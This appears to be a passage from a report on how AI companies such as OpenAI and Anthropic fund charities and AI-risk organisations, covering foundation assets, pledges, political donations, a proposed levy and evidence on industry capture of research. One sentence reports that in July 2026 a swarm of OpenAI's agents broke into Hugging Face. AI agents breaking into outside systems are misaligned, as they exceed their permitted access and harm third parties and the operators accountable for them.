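The comparison is harsh for 2025, because the restructuring happened only two months before the end of the year, the shares had no public market, and a private foundation would have had until the end of 2026 to make the payment. Giving has risen steeply since. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Times report, says that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. But even $1 billion is only 0.6 per cent of the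 assets in the filing, and the shares have almost certainly gained value since.

The 5 per cent rule does not appear to apply to the foundation. The Times describes it as "not private", and ordinary public charities have no minimum payout. However, Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a commercial grants database, attributes its list of OpenAI's past grants to the tax form that private foundations use. The database is more likely to be wrong about the form, because the Times had obtained the new filing itself. The foundation's stake also suggests that it is not a private foundation, because a private foundation may not normally hold more than 20 per cent of a company's voting shares, and its insiders' shares count towards that limit.

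As a public charity, the foundation must still spend its money on charitable purposes and name the organisations it supports in a public return. But the return for 2025 did not become public until December 2026. On the same timetable, outsiders will not have a complete list of the 2026 grants until late 2027.

Almost none of the 2025 money went to AI-risk organisations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community groups in December 2025, nearly all of the year's total. The foundation later added $9.5 million, mostly for health organisations.

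OpenAI's nonprofit supported work on AI risk on a small scale before the restructuring. Its entry in the Kindora database lists Superalignment grants of $950,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, $1 million for the AI Safety Fund, and two grants of $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety. The database dates many of these to 2025, but they would not fit into that year's $41 million alongside the community grants, so the dates are probably those of the filings. If the entry is right, the Center for AI Safety has already taken a small amount of money from OpenAI.

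In 2026 the foundation's giving grew mainly in other fields. In April it announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and in September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Another $50 million went to 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts or local news (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have also announced a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI.

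The foundation funds work on AI risk through a programme it calls "AI resilience". Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in mid-2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for the programme, about twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in its main round that year. However, the programme has four parts: defence against engineered pandemics, computer security, the effect of AI on young people, and "AI model safety", which is about keeping AI systems honest and under human control. Only the last is wholly about the behaviour of AI systems, although the work on pandemics and computer security may also reduce serious harm from AI.

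Zaremba gave no breakdown of the $130 million and named no recipients, so it is impossible to say how much is for model safety. He promised that the foundation would publish the grants soon, but in late September his essay was still the latest news of the programme on the OpenAI Foundation homepage. If the figure was still $130 million when total approvals reached $1 billion, AI resilience accounted for 13 per cent of the money, and model safety for some part of that. The true share could be higher if the foundation approved more grants in the autumn.

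Zaremba wrote that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate the safety of models, and an evaluator could reasonably read this as an invitation to apply. But the foundation chose him, a co-founder of OpenAI, to run the programme whose recipients are the most likely to criticise OpenAI. For its health work, it hired Jacob Trefethen, an experienced grantmaker, from Coefficient Giving (Almeida, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety*). One innocent explanation is that few people outside the companies know as much about the technology. The foundation has also brought in some knowledge of the outside field, since Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026.

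The foundation may give more. It has pledged $25 billion in the long run to health and AI resilience together, with no guaranteed share for either. When Euronews (2025) reported the pledge, the foundation had not said how fast it would spend the money. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic arranged things the other way round. The OpenAI Foundation formally controls a company, whereas Anthropic controls its fund.

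Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5 per cent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. It had transferred 846,840,960 shares by the time it published its final prospectus on 19 November, according to a detailed account of the prospectus in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). The transfer implies that the stockholders had agreed, although the newspaper does not mention a vote.

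KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and 5 per cent of that is $75 billion. Multiplying the number of shares by their price gives $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83 and $75.3 billion at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. If the fund gave away 1 per cent of this in a year and spent it all on AI risk, it would spend nearly twelve times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

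The board may also add up to 2 per cent of Anthropic's stock to the fund each time the share price rises by half. It decides each time how much to add, if any. The first threshold is $124.50 and the next is $186.75. To prevent a brief spike from counting, the closing price must have been above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above it. At the first threshold, an extra 2 per cent would be worth roughly $42 billion.

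For now the board also decides what the fund gives away. Once it has approved separate rules for the fund, four managers will make those decisions. Three of them co-founded Anthropic: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Jack Clark. The fourth is Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.

He is not exactly an outsider either. He chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's directors and whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors. A company belonging to the co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three. So outside investors cannot force the fund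 to do anything. This protects the fund from shareholders who would rather have the money themselves, but it does not protect an AI-risk organisation from Anthropic.

The fund's legal form gives Anthropic wide discretion. The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic, which says it chose this form over a charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. An LLC has no minimum payout and does not file the public return in which a charity lists its grants. As a listed company, Anthropic must report its finances to investors, but it does not have to name every nonprofit the fund supports. The LLC could also spend money in ways a charity could not, and the legal form itself does not prevent a parent company from taking assets back. The rules that the board has yet to approve could close some of these gaps. Anthropic has promised more detail in the coming months.

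In its statements so far, Anthropic has not promised anything to AI-risk organisations. It writes that its research on AI safety and on how models work internally has commercial value as well as public benefit, so it keeps this work inside the company. The fund is for things the company cannot easily do itself, such as making large donations to traditional nonprofits or paying particular groups of people directly. The example Anthropic develops is help for workers who lose out to AI. A large grant to an evaluator or a policy institute is possible, since it would be a donation to a nonprofit, but applicants would have no published programme to cite.

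There is a case for the fund supporting outside safety work because Anthropic does so much of its own, and a company's researchers, however good, are badly placed to check the company. Anthropic has said it would prefer its evaluators to be paid from a pool, but it is still unclear whether it will use the fund to help build one.

### Founders' pledges and the staff match

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. The prospectus, as reported by 日本時事新聞, calls this a voluntary statement of intent that each founder can revoke. The timing, amount and recipients will depend on the founders' circumstances, tax and the market. These terms are normal for a philanthropic pledge, and there is no particular reason to doubt the founders' sincerity. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, remembers discussing which charitable causes could do the most good with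 Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students. But an organisation cannot rely on a pledge to hire people, as the recipients of FTX's promises found out.

When employees donate shares to charity, Anthropic donates more shares to match. Early employees could get a match of three to one, according to Olson, so someone who gave shares worth $1 million would have directed $4 million to charity. About half the staff take part. Matching cost the company $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6 per cent of its operating costs. Anthropic issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter and nearly 28 million more after the end of September, together worth about $4.9 billion at the offer price.

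Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff scheme together devote about a fifth of its stock to the public benefit. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $300 billion. The fund holds $75 billion of it, so about three-quarters depends on what the founders and employees do with their own shares. An organisation seeking money would probably do better to get to know a few dozen of these people than to wait for the fund.

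Little is publicly known about where the donated shares have gone, partly because of donor-advised funds, which suit gifts of shares. The donor puts shares into an account at a public charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the charity on which organisations to support. No law sets a deadline for distributing the money. The charity lists its grants in its tax return but does not have to say which donor suggested them. Billions of dollars can therefore count as donated before any working organisation receives money, and a nonprofit may receive money from an Anthropic employee without outsiders being able to tell.

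Some of the money will probably go through existing grantmakers. Anthropic executives are known to favour Coefficient Giving, although Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." An AI-risk organisation with a Coefficient grant may therefore come to depend on money from Anthropic shares, even though the public record names only Coefficient as the source of the grant.

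Anthropic does not choose which organisations its founders and staff support. This matters for staff donations because several thousand people are unlikely to agree on which critics deserve money, and some may give to organisations that their managers find irritating. It matters less for the founders' donations, because three of the founders are also due to manage the Public Benefit Fund. If a nonprofit offended Dario Amodei in one role, he would be unlikely to forget it in another.

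### Credits, access and other help in kind

Companies rarely publish a budget for in-kind support. The policy grants that OpenAI announced in August are an exception, since the company stated a limit of $1 million in credits. That figure is a better guide to how much recipients could use than to what the grants cost OpenAI, because a company can supply its own product for less than it charges customers.

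Much of this support comes on general terms not designed for AI-risk organisations. For instance, Anthropic offers 10,000 scientists free use of Claude for up to a year and gives discounts to nonprofits. A safety researcher who qualifies gets the same terms as a chemist, and the company has little reason to ask what either is working on. But when a company gives free tokens to an evaluator, it knows exactly who is using them and why, and the evaluator needs them to judge that company's model.

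No law requires a company to provide or continue this support, and neither side has to disclose the amount. The public knows about METR's free tokens because METR chose to disclose them.

### Political money and Public First Action

Some of the money AI companies spend on AI risk goes to political campaigning, which this report does not count as philanthropy. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safeguards on AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set it up in response to Leading the Future, a campaign network with far more money, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

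Public First Action is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Unlike a charity, it may lobby without limit and may support candidates, as long as supporting candidates is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable tax deduction, and it does not have to disclose their names. It can also give money to political committees that must name their donors, but a committee may then list Public First Action as the source without naming Public First Action's own donors.

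The public knows about the $20 million because Anthropic announced it. If another AI company, a founder or fifty Anthropic employees had given as much without announcing it, voters would have no easy way to find out. This makes it hard to judge how far the group represents a broad public and how far it represents one company that wants rules its rivals oppose. Anthropic has since promised that the Public Benefit Fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but that promise does not cover gifts from the company itself, such as the one in February.

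An AI-risk charity can have good reasons to stay separate from Public First Action even if it agrees with all of the group's positions. If the two share staff, offices or donors, opponents will treat the charity's research as part of the campaign. The charity can publish its own donor list, as Epoch AI does, but it cannot publish Public First Action's.

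## The case for asking AI companies for money

Companies choose whom to fund partly by what they hope to get from the gift. An organisation that knows what a company wants can guess whether it has any chance of getting money and what the donor might expect later.

### Why a company might give

An AI model that ignores instructions or helps criminals is dangerous and bad for sales, so some research on AI risk is also product development. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) makes this point about alignment, and advises governments and other public-interest funders to support specifically the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. A company that wants safer products will favour technical groups whose methods it can use. It may also prefer to do the work itself, as Anthropic does with research that has commercial value. That leaves outside groups with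 projects useful enough to interest a company but not useful enough for it to want to run them itself.

A serious accident could bring regulation, probably for other companies as well as the one that caused it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, an AI-risk nonprofit, was one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach, according to Semafor. A company that fears another such episode has a reason to support evaluators and security specialists, who might catch the problem early or explain it credibly afterwards. It has much less reason to support PauseAI, which would cite the accident as grounds for halting AI development. This motive is an inference from the companies' interests, since a company announcing a gift would rather talk about the public benefit.

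Companies that want to recruit researchers ought to favour training programmes and university laboratories when they give money. OpenAI's 2023 fellowships for graduate students fit that pattern. But *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal written soon after the Frontier Model Forum announced its AI Safety Fund, criticises the big companies for funding established researchers and doing little to train newcomers. It adds that people trained with independent grants had gone on to work with or for those companies. Companies have little need to fund a programme if they can hire its graduates when somebody else pays for it. A training programme asking them for money could fairly point out that they benefit from training others have paid for.

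Gifts can also improve a company's reputation. Wallace-Wells (2026), in *What Will Happen When the A.I. Barons Give Back?*, observes that as a backlash against AI grew, AI billionaires began to float ideas such as a universal basic income paid in computing power. A donor with this motive will favour causes that the public already likes. Anthropic's fellowship scheme for nonprofits, Claude Corps, offers at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits for Claude. Daniela Amodei said she hoped it was "a good idea that can take root" (Fortune, 2026). There is no particular reason to doubt her, but the scheme will also get several hundred nonprofits used to Claude.

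An AI company gains little credit from funding an evaluator that nobody believes. If it cares about its reputation, it therefore has some reason not to interfere with the evaluator's work, though that reason is weakest just before the evaluator publishes something damaging to the company.

Some founders are sincerely worried about AI, and several were interested in charity long before they had much money to give. In 2010 Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell, which recommends charities, about his donation the previous year (Olson). Sincerely worried donors are the most likely to fund theorists and outright critics, whose work does nothing for the company's sales. But they may have other priorities. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, July 2026) describes a surge of gifts from people in the industry, following a popular technology podcast, to improve the lives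 of chickens, pigs and other farm animals.

### Making the companies that create the risk pay

AI companies earn money from products whose worst accidents would mostly hurt other people. If charities pay to study the dangers, the companies and their shareholders get some of their safety work free. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, about eight months before OpenAI needed its help. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. By this argument, OpenAI should have been contributing to Redwood's running costs all along. However, Redwood's analysis was probably worth more to outsiders because Coefficient funded Redwood.

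Daniela Amodei came close to accepting the principle in a statement welcoming Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, to a role at Anthropic. She said the company has "a dual responsibility to understand those effects and to act on them". But she was talking about AI's effects on the economy, and a company can act on those without giving money to potential critics.

If the companies have a duty to pay, it is odd to let them decide how much to pay and to whom. A levy would remove both choices. The law would set a rate, perhaps a small percentage of revenue or of spending on computing power, and a public body would distribute the proceeds, so no company could cut off a recipient it disliked. Britain did something like this for gambling in 2025, when a compulsory levy replaced a system in which betting firms largely chose how much to give to research and treatment. The objection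 to voluntary giving was much the same there.

Even a levy of 0.1% on operating costs would raise a useful amount. Judging by the cost of its staff match, Anthropic's operating costs in the first nine months of 2026 were roughly $35 billion, so the levy would have raised about $35 million from that company alone, nearly as much as Coefficient's grant to Redwood. A levy would also reach firms that would never donate. When giving is voluntary, the company most worried about AI pays the most, while a careless competitor pays nothing and has more left to spend on building models.

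The public already pays for part of the voluntary giving through tax breaks. In Asterisk's debate *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger argued that large gifts are much like small ones, and that people should be free to give according to their own values. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, disagreed and asked why donors should get tax subsidies and limited accountability for pursuing their private idea of the good. Berger had said earlier in the debate that the tax rules favour the rich. Donors can give away shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax, and people with higher incomes save more tax on each dollar they give. A reader commenting on Ransohoff's essay made the case for taxation more bluntly, writing that the country already has the IRS as a tool for distributing an extra $50 billion a year.

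A levy also has weaknesses. Legislators would have to pass it, and a hostile government could cut the recipients' funding or steer their work. It seems very unlikely that any government would use a levy to pay for PauseAI's protests. Berger also says that government AI institutes have so far struggled to keep their staff. He sees philanthropy as a way to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and regulators could later hire the people it trains.

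No such levy on AI companies exists yet, so an organisation that must pay salaries next year cannot choose it over a grant. It can ask for the grant and argue for a levy as well. But a company that dislikes the idea can cite its gifts as proof that a levy is unnecessary, and an organisation that depends on those gifts would find it hard to rebut that convincingly.

### How much money there might be

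For many fundraisers, the amount of money matters more than any principle. The figure they hear most often is Berger's $40 billion or so a year in new American giving from AI wealth, which comes from Nan Ransohoff's estimate. Ransohoff calls the sum "directional napkin math", as quoted in Kling's *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026* (2026). Ransohoff's range runs from about $37 billion to $100 billion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*. Berger thinks the assets might now be about $400 billion, and that spending a tenth of them each year is "not a crazy assumption".

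He compares $40 billion to four or five Gates Foundations. It would be a modest addition to American charity as a whole, which Stevens (2026), in *In nearly 2 decades of leading philanthropy at the Milken Institute*, puts at $617 billion a year. But if much of it went to AI risk, that field's funding would grow enormously. One per cent would be $400 million, more than six times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed in its main round in 2026.

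The projection assumed that both companies would list their shares, which Anthropic has now done, and that the shares would hold their value. Berger warned at the Asterisk debate that the estimate depends on two companies whose valuations could swing widely.

The rate of spending is at least as doubtful. Reich pointed out that in earlier booms even the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year, and one per cent of that would be $40 million to $60 million, less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund already gives. This is probably too gloomy, because his figure seems to describe giving from whole fortunes, whereas Ransohoff's 10 per cent applies to money already meant for charity. Reich also said that AI donors might give faster, because anyone who expects AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years has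 little reason to save the money for later.

Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation, which holds roughly half the assets, will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out about 5 per cent a year. If everyone spent at that rate, the total would be $20 billion a year. Much of the other half may go through donor-advised funds. Berger and Reich accepted that these accounts pay out roughly 15 to 20 per cent a year on average, but Reich noted that some sit untouched for decades. He expects young employees with demanding jobs to be tempted to put the money in such an account and decide later.

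There is also no guarantee that the money will go to AI safety. The Center for Global Development has already proposed that the new donors pay for vaccines against diseases of the world's poorest people, which is a good cause and easier to explain. Berger expects historically large increases in giving for AI safety. Even so, a sensible AI-risk organisation would treat the $40 billion as a reason to start talking to donors, but would not hire anyone because of it.

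A large gift can also be worth less than it appears. If an AI company gives an evaluator $1 million, a foundation may decide that the evaluator needs its money less and cut its own grant by $300,000, so the evaluator gains only $700,000. It may gain even less if other donors dislike the company and stop giving. The field loses less than the evaluator does, because the foundation may give the $300,000 to another AI-risk organisation. But money from a company the evaluator assesses has still replaced money from a donor with no product to defend.

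Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe what other donors would have done without the company's money. An applicant can at least ask its existing funders whether they would give less before accepting the money. It can also suggest that the company pay for something other donors have approved but cannot afford, as OpenAI says it did with the UK's Alignment Project.

### Few donors and scarce staff

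AI-risk organisations depend on a handful of people. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,305,000 from Jaan Tallinn for the AI Futures Project and $351,000 from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz together for AI Impacts, another research group. Coefficient Giving's donors are only slightly more varied than they were. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that donors other than her and her husband, Moskovitz, provided over $200 million in 2025. The total that year was over $1 billion (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so roughly four-fifths came from one couple. Those figures cover all of Coefficient's causes, not only AI.

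There are so few donors that an organisation can close because one of them changes its mind. Even a good idea may get no money if Coefficient and Tallinn both dislike it. A company could fund work they had turned down, and would give the recipient another source of money if it fell out with one of them.

However, an AI company's donations would depend on the value of AI companies, as much of the existing donors' money does. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, Moskovitz was an early backer, and Anthropic's staff are likely to give partly through Coefficient. TNW describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that it would rise and fall with those valuations. A slump in AI shares could shrink all these donors' budgets at once, so adding an AI company to its donors might make an organisation hardly any safer in a crash. If it could find a donor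 whose fortune came from property or shipping, it would be better protected.

Evaluators feel the shortage of money most when hiring, as METR has found, because they compete with AI companies for the same people. A company grant could narrow the pay gap. This is perhaps the most practical argument for asking. Asking the companies is also somewhat fair, since their salaries made evaluators so expensive to staff.

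Few researchers will turn down a permanent job at an AI company for a salary that a nonprofit can guarantee for only twelve months, so a grant over several years would do much more for recruitment than a larger one that ends sooner. OpenAI's six-month policy grants were too short to solve this problem. Grants could also raise salaries without adding staff. The profession is small, and if every evaluator received a grant and raised its salaries, some of the money would go into moving people from one nonprofit to another. The field gains when the money keeps somebody who would have joined a company, or attracts somebody new.

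### Working ties, and what they cost the company

A grant can win the recipient supporters inside the company. Someone there has to read its proposals and reports, and an engineer who has helped to choose a project is more likely to use the results. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which academics with industry funding published more than others and said that the money let them take on more novel and interesting topics. Companies may simply pick productive researchers, but the finding still suggests that company money doesn't always make research worse.

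Refusing a grant does not make a researcher independent of the industry. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one that someone else had already trained on a large body of text. Nearly all such models came from companies. An academic who relies on a company's model every day might reasonably doubt that refusing its money would do much to protect their independence.

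But people can build such ties without a grant. In an early post answering questions about its fundraising, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addressed what it would do that Google would not. It replied that it worked on basic theory that industry was neglecting, and that it talked regularly with researchers in companies. According to MIRI, these researchers often said that a tool would be useful, that they were not working on it themselves, and that they would like to hear of any answers. MIRI described its relations with industry as good and did not suggest that Google should pay. It saw value in having "an impartial third party that answers to the public rather than to its shareholders" develop the tools. It also promised not to change its research problems to win a grant.

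The institute had courted the technology industry in other ways since it was called the Singularity Institute. Its strategic plan from that time quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written that ideas like the institute's had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". Lanier was describing what influential technologists believed, and the institute evidently took this as encouragement. His remark falls well short of an argument for corporate grants, but it helps explain why the field looked to technology for donors.

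Friendly relations also benefit the company, and may cost it very little. Aitken and colleagues mention studies that describe support for AI ethics research as a way for technology firms to gain social capital and a favourable image. Based on its operating costs, Anthropic spends $1 million about every eleven minutes. Delaying a new model for a month to fix a safety problem would cost far more. If a $1 million grant would win nearly as much goodwill among officials and journalists as the delay, a company that wanted only goodwill would choose the grant.

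The recipient can still do good research with $1 million. But people who would otherwise have pressed for the delay may relax because the company seems to be on their side. Before accepting, an organisation could ask what the company is doing about safety that costs it real money. If the answer is very little, the gift is more likely to be a substitute for action.

### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how much credibility an organisation can lose before a gift does it more harm than good. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an evaluator has a budget, B, of $4 million and an AI company offers it a gift, G, of $1 million. If other donors withdraw $300,000 in response, the additional share of the gift, a, is 0.7, and the evaluator would spend $4.7 million.

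Suppose also that the value of its work equals its spending multiplied by its credibility, and that accepting the gift reduces its credibility by a fraction, d. The gift is worth taking if

(B + aG) × (1 − d) > B

which rearranges to

d < aG / (B + aG) = 0.7 / 4.7, or about 15 per cent.

If the evaluator loses 10 per cent of its credibility, its work is worth the equivalent of $4.23 million at full credibility, slightly more than before. If it loses 20 per cent, the figure falls to $3.76 million, and the evaluator does less good than before despite having more staff. The amount of credibility it can lose before it does less good varies considerably with the assumptions.

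| Assumption | Largest loss of credibility at which the gift still pays |
|---|---|
| The example as given | 15% |
| No other donor withdraws (a = 1) | 20% |
| Other donors withdraw $700,000 (a = 0.3) | 7% |
| The gift lasts one year, but the loss of credibility lasts three | 5.5% |
| The company gives $4 million instead of $1 million | 41% |

The case in which the damage outlasts the money is probably the most realistic of these, because people may remember who paid for a report long after the evaluator has spent the grant. The last row is a weak argument for asking for more, since getting half of its budget from a company would presumably harm an evaluator's credibility much more than getting a fifth.

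The formula treats credibility as equally important to everything an organisation does. That is roughly right for an evaluator, whose readers mostly have to take its findings on trust. It is less accurate for a group working on alignment theory, because other mathematicians can check a proof regardless of who funded it. Suppose only a fifth of the theory group's value depends on outsiders' trust, perhaps because it needs some trust to recruit students and get its papers read. The same gift would then be worth taking unless the group lost more than about 74 per cent of its credibility, which is five times the evaluator's limit.

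The evaluator is also likely to lose credibility faster than a theory group. If an evaluator takes money from OpenAI and then reports that OpenAI's latest model is safe, almost anyone can see what OpenAI stood to gain, whereas few readers will suspect that OpenAI funded a theory group to get a particular theorem.

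## How donors shape which questions and organisations get support

A company that funds a theory group but turns down a group that drafts laws affects what the field works on, even if it doesn't care which theorems the theory group proves. Every donor has this kind of influence, whether or not it has a stake in AI.

### Selection without orders

Two equally good organisations might each start with a budget of $1 million, one designing safety tests that AI companies can adopt and the other drafting laws to limit how powerful a model anyone may train. If donors find the first slightly more sensible, its budget might grow by 30 per cent a year while the other's grows by 5 per cent. After five years, the first would have about $3.7 million and the second less than $1.3 million. The first would then account for about three-quarters of their combined spending, even though nobody had cut the second's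 budget or told it what to write.

Applicants notice which proposals succeed. A researcher who would like to study legal limits but needs a salary may propose a safety test instead, and may come to find tests more interesting. The larger organisation also trains most of the newcomers, some of whom later advise donors or become grantmakers. By then, legal limits may seem an odd subject because so few experienced people work on them.

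Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also influences research in this way, although it has no AI product to sell. In early 2025 it published a call for technical safety proposals that named its priority research directions. According to Berger, the call helped raise its giving in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Many of the winners presumably wanted to work on those topics anyway, so we can't infer from the increase how many people changed direction. But the call gave anyone choosing a research topic that year a good reason to consider the funder's priorities.

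Coefficient's grantmakers also shape individual projects. In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of them wrote that staff often do "some creative steering and reshaping" of the proposals they receive. Grantmakers also look for gaps, recruit a founder to fill each one and help the new organisation start. Berger has warned colleagues against treating recipients "almost like subcontractors". The steering does not necessarily favour AI companies, since the projects Coefficient wants to start include more outside auditors and a credible scorecard of the companies' conduct.

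Even a shortage of grantmakers affects who gets money. According to the same post, each grantmaker Coefficient doesn't hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A reader who has helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants said that five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants more varied donors, because extra money would do too little good by Coefficient's standards, or because nobody has had time to look at it. An organisation that a busy grantmaker already knows must have an advantage.

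### Technology firms compared with tobacco firms

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology firms' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it could point to over $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but the people who chose the projects were usually lawyers, and they refused any proposal that accepted that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred basic research on cancer, or studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds, so even honest research could help the cigarette companies.

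Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to any financial tie, such as a doctoral fellowship or a past job. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

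| Professors whose funding the study could establish | Had won company grants or awards | Had any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97 per cent figure is the most striking but probably the least informative. It counts a summer internship the same as a large research grant, and it excludes 16 ethics professors whose funding was unclear. If none of those 16 had a financial tie to a technology company, the figure would be 65 per cent, and the share with grants or awards would fall from 58 to 39 per cent. Such a tie did not stop Mohamed Abdalla, who had once interned at Google, from writing the paper.

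The ethics professors were also no more likely to have received company money than AI professors in general. The companies may have been funding AI research in general, including work by people who also wrote about ethics. The study did not compare the topics that funded and unfunded professors chose, which would be the most direct test of whether the money changed the agenda.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can influence research even if the funder doesn't intend it to, when the people applying and the people choosing have different ideas of what ethics is. They don't claim that technology firms set out to influence academics. The tobacco companies' intentions became public only because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and no lawsuit has done the same for technology firms. They also concede that four elite universities may not be typical, and that most people think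 technology firms have done more good than harm. They admit they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke a gut reaction, because early readers could not see how funding might sway research, which is a good reason to judge their figures separately from the analogy.

They mainly recommend that people who study technology's effects on society be financially independent of technology companies, though they consider company money acceptable for work on many technical problems.

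In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation by calling for more evidence, and they are wary of similar calls about AI. One article that called for a high standard of evidence before drastic regulation had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed roles in companies, including a vice-president at Meta. A note was later added saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the article still did not name them.

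Those roles don't make the article's argument wrong. But if donors come to treat only already measured harms as serious evidence, organisations that study dangers that haven't happened yet will look unscientific and find it harder to raise money.

### Research agendas in other industries

Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how corporate sponsors influence the choice of research questions in many fields. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises their findings. In 19 of the studies, companies tended to favour research on things they could sell. Food companies, for instance, usually paid for work on single nutrients, which a manufacturer can add to a product, rather than on whole diets.

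Another seven studies drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which revealed plans to promote research that supported the companies' policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The last ten studies examined researchers' experiences, and linked industry funding to a shift towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should help set the research agenda, and those who accepted its money were more likely to think it should.

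Industry funding can produce what Bero calls "distracting research", which draws attention away from the harm a product does. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), she described a tobacco-funded centre for indoor air research. Its peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as fumes from carpets and whether office plants improved the air, but none concentrated on second-hand smoke. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a similar pattern in projects sponsored by food companies, of which 40 per cent looked at lack of exercise and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Even if all these studies were accurate, together they could give the public a misleading picture.

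This evidence comes from other industries and is mostly about health, and even there researchers disagree. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies in which commercial ties skewed academic agendas and others in which they had no significant effect. It also notes that surveys and interviews may miss such effects because researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

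The closest parallel in AI would be a company that paid for research on criminals who misuse its models but never for research on whether it should train the next one. The AI Safety Fund's calls for work on biological and computer security fit that pattern, but they also fit a sincere belief that those dangers are urgent, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell which explanation is right. Aitken and colleagues argue more generally that it is extremely hard to tell capture from useful collaboration without proof of intent or knowledge of what would have happened otherwise.

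### Anthropic's wealth and the organisations that judge Anthropic

In 2026 some people in and around effective altruism began to argue that the AI-risk field was gradually losing its independence to its own donors. The movement had encouraged people worried about AI to work on it, and some of them joined Anthropic and became rich. They now plan to give away much of their wealth, often to AI-risk organisations and on the advice of grantmakers from the same circles. Some of those organisations evaluate Anthropic or propose rules for it. If they come to rely on this money, they may become less able to conclude that Anthropic should be stopped.

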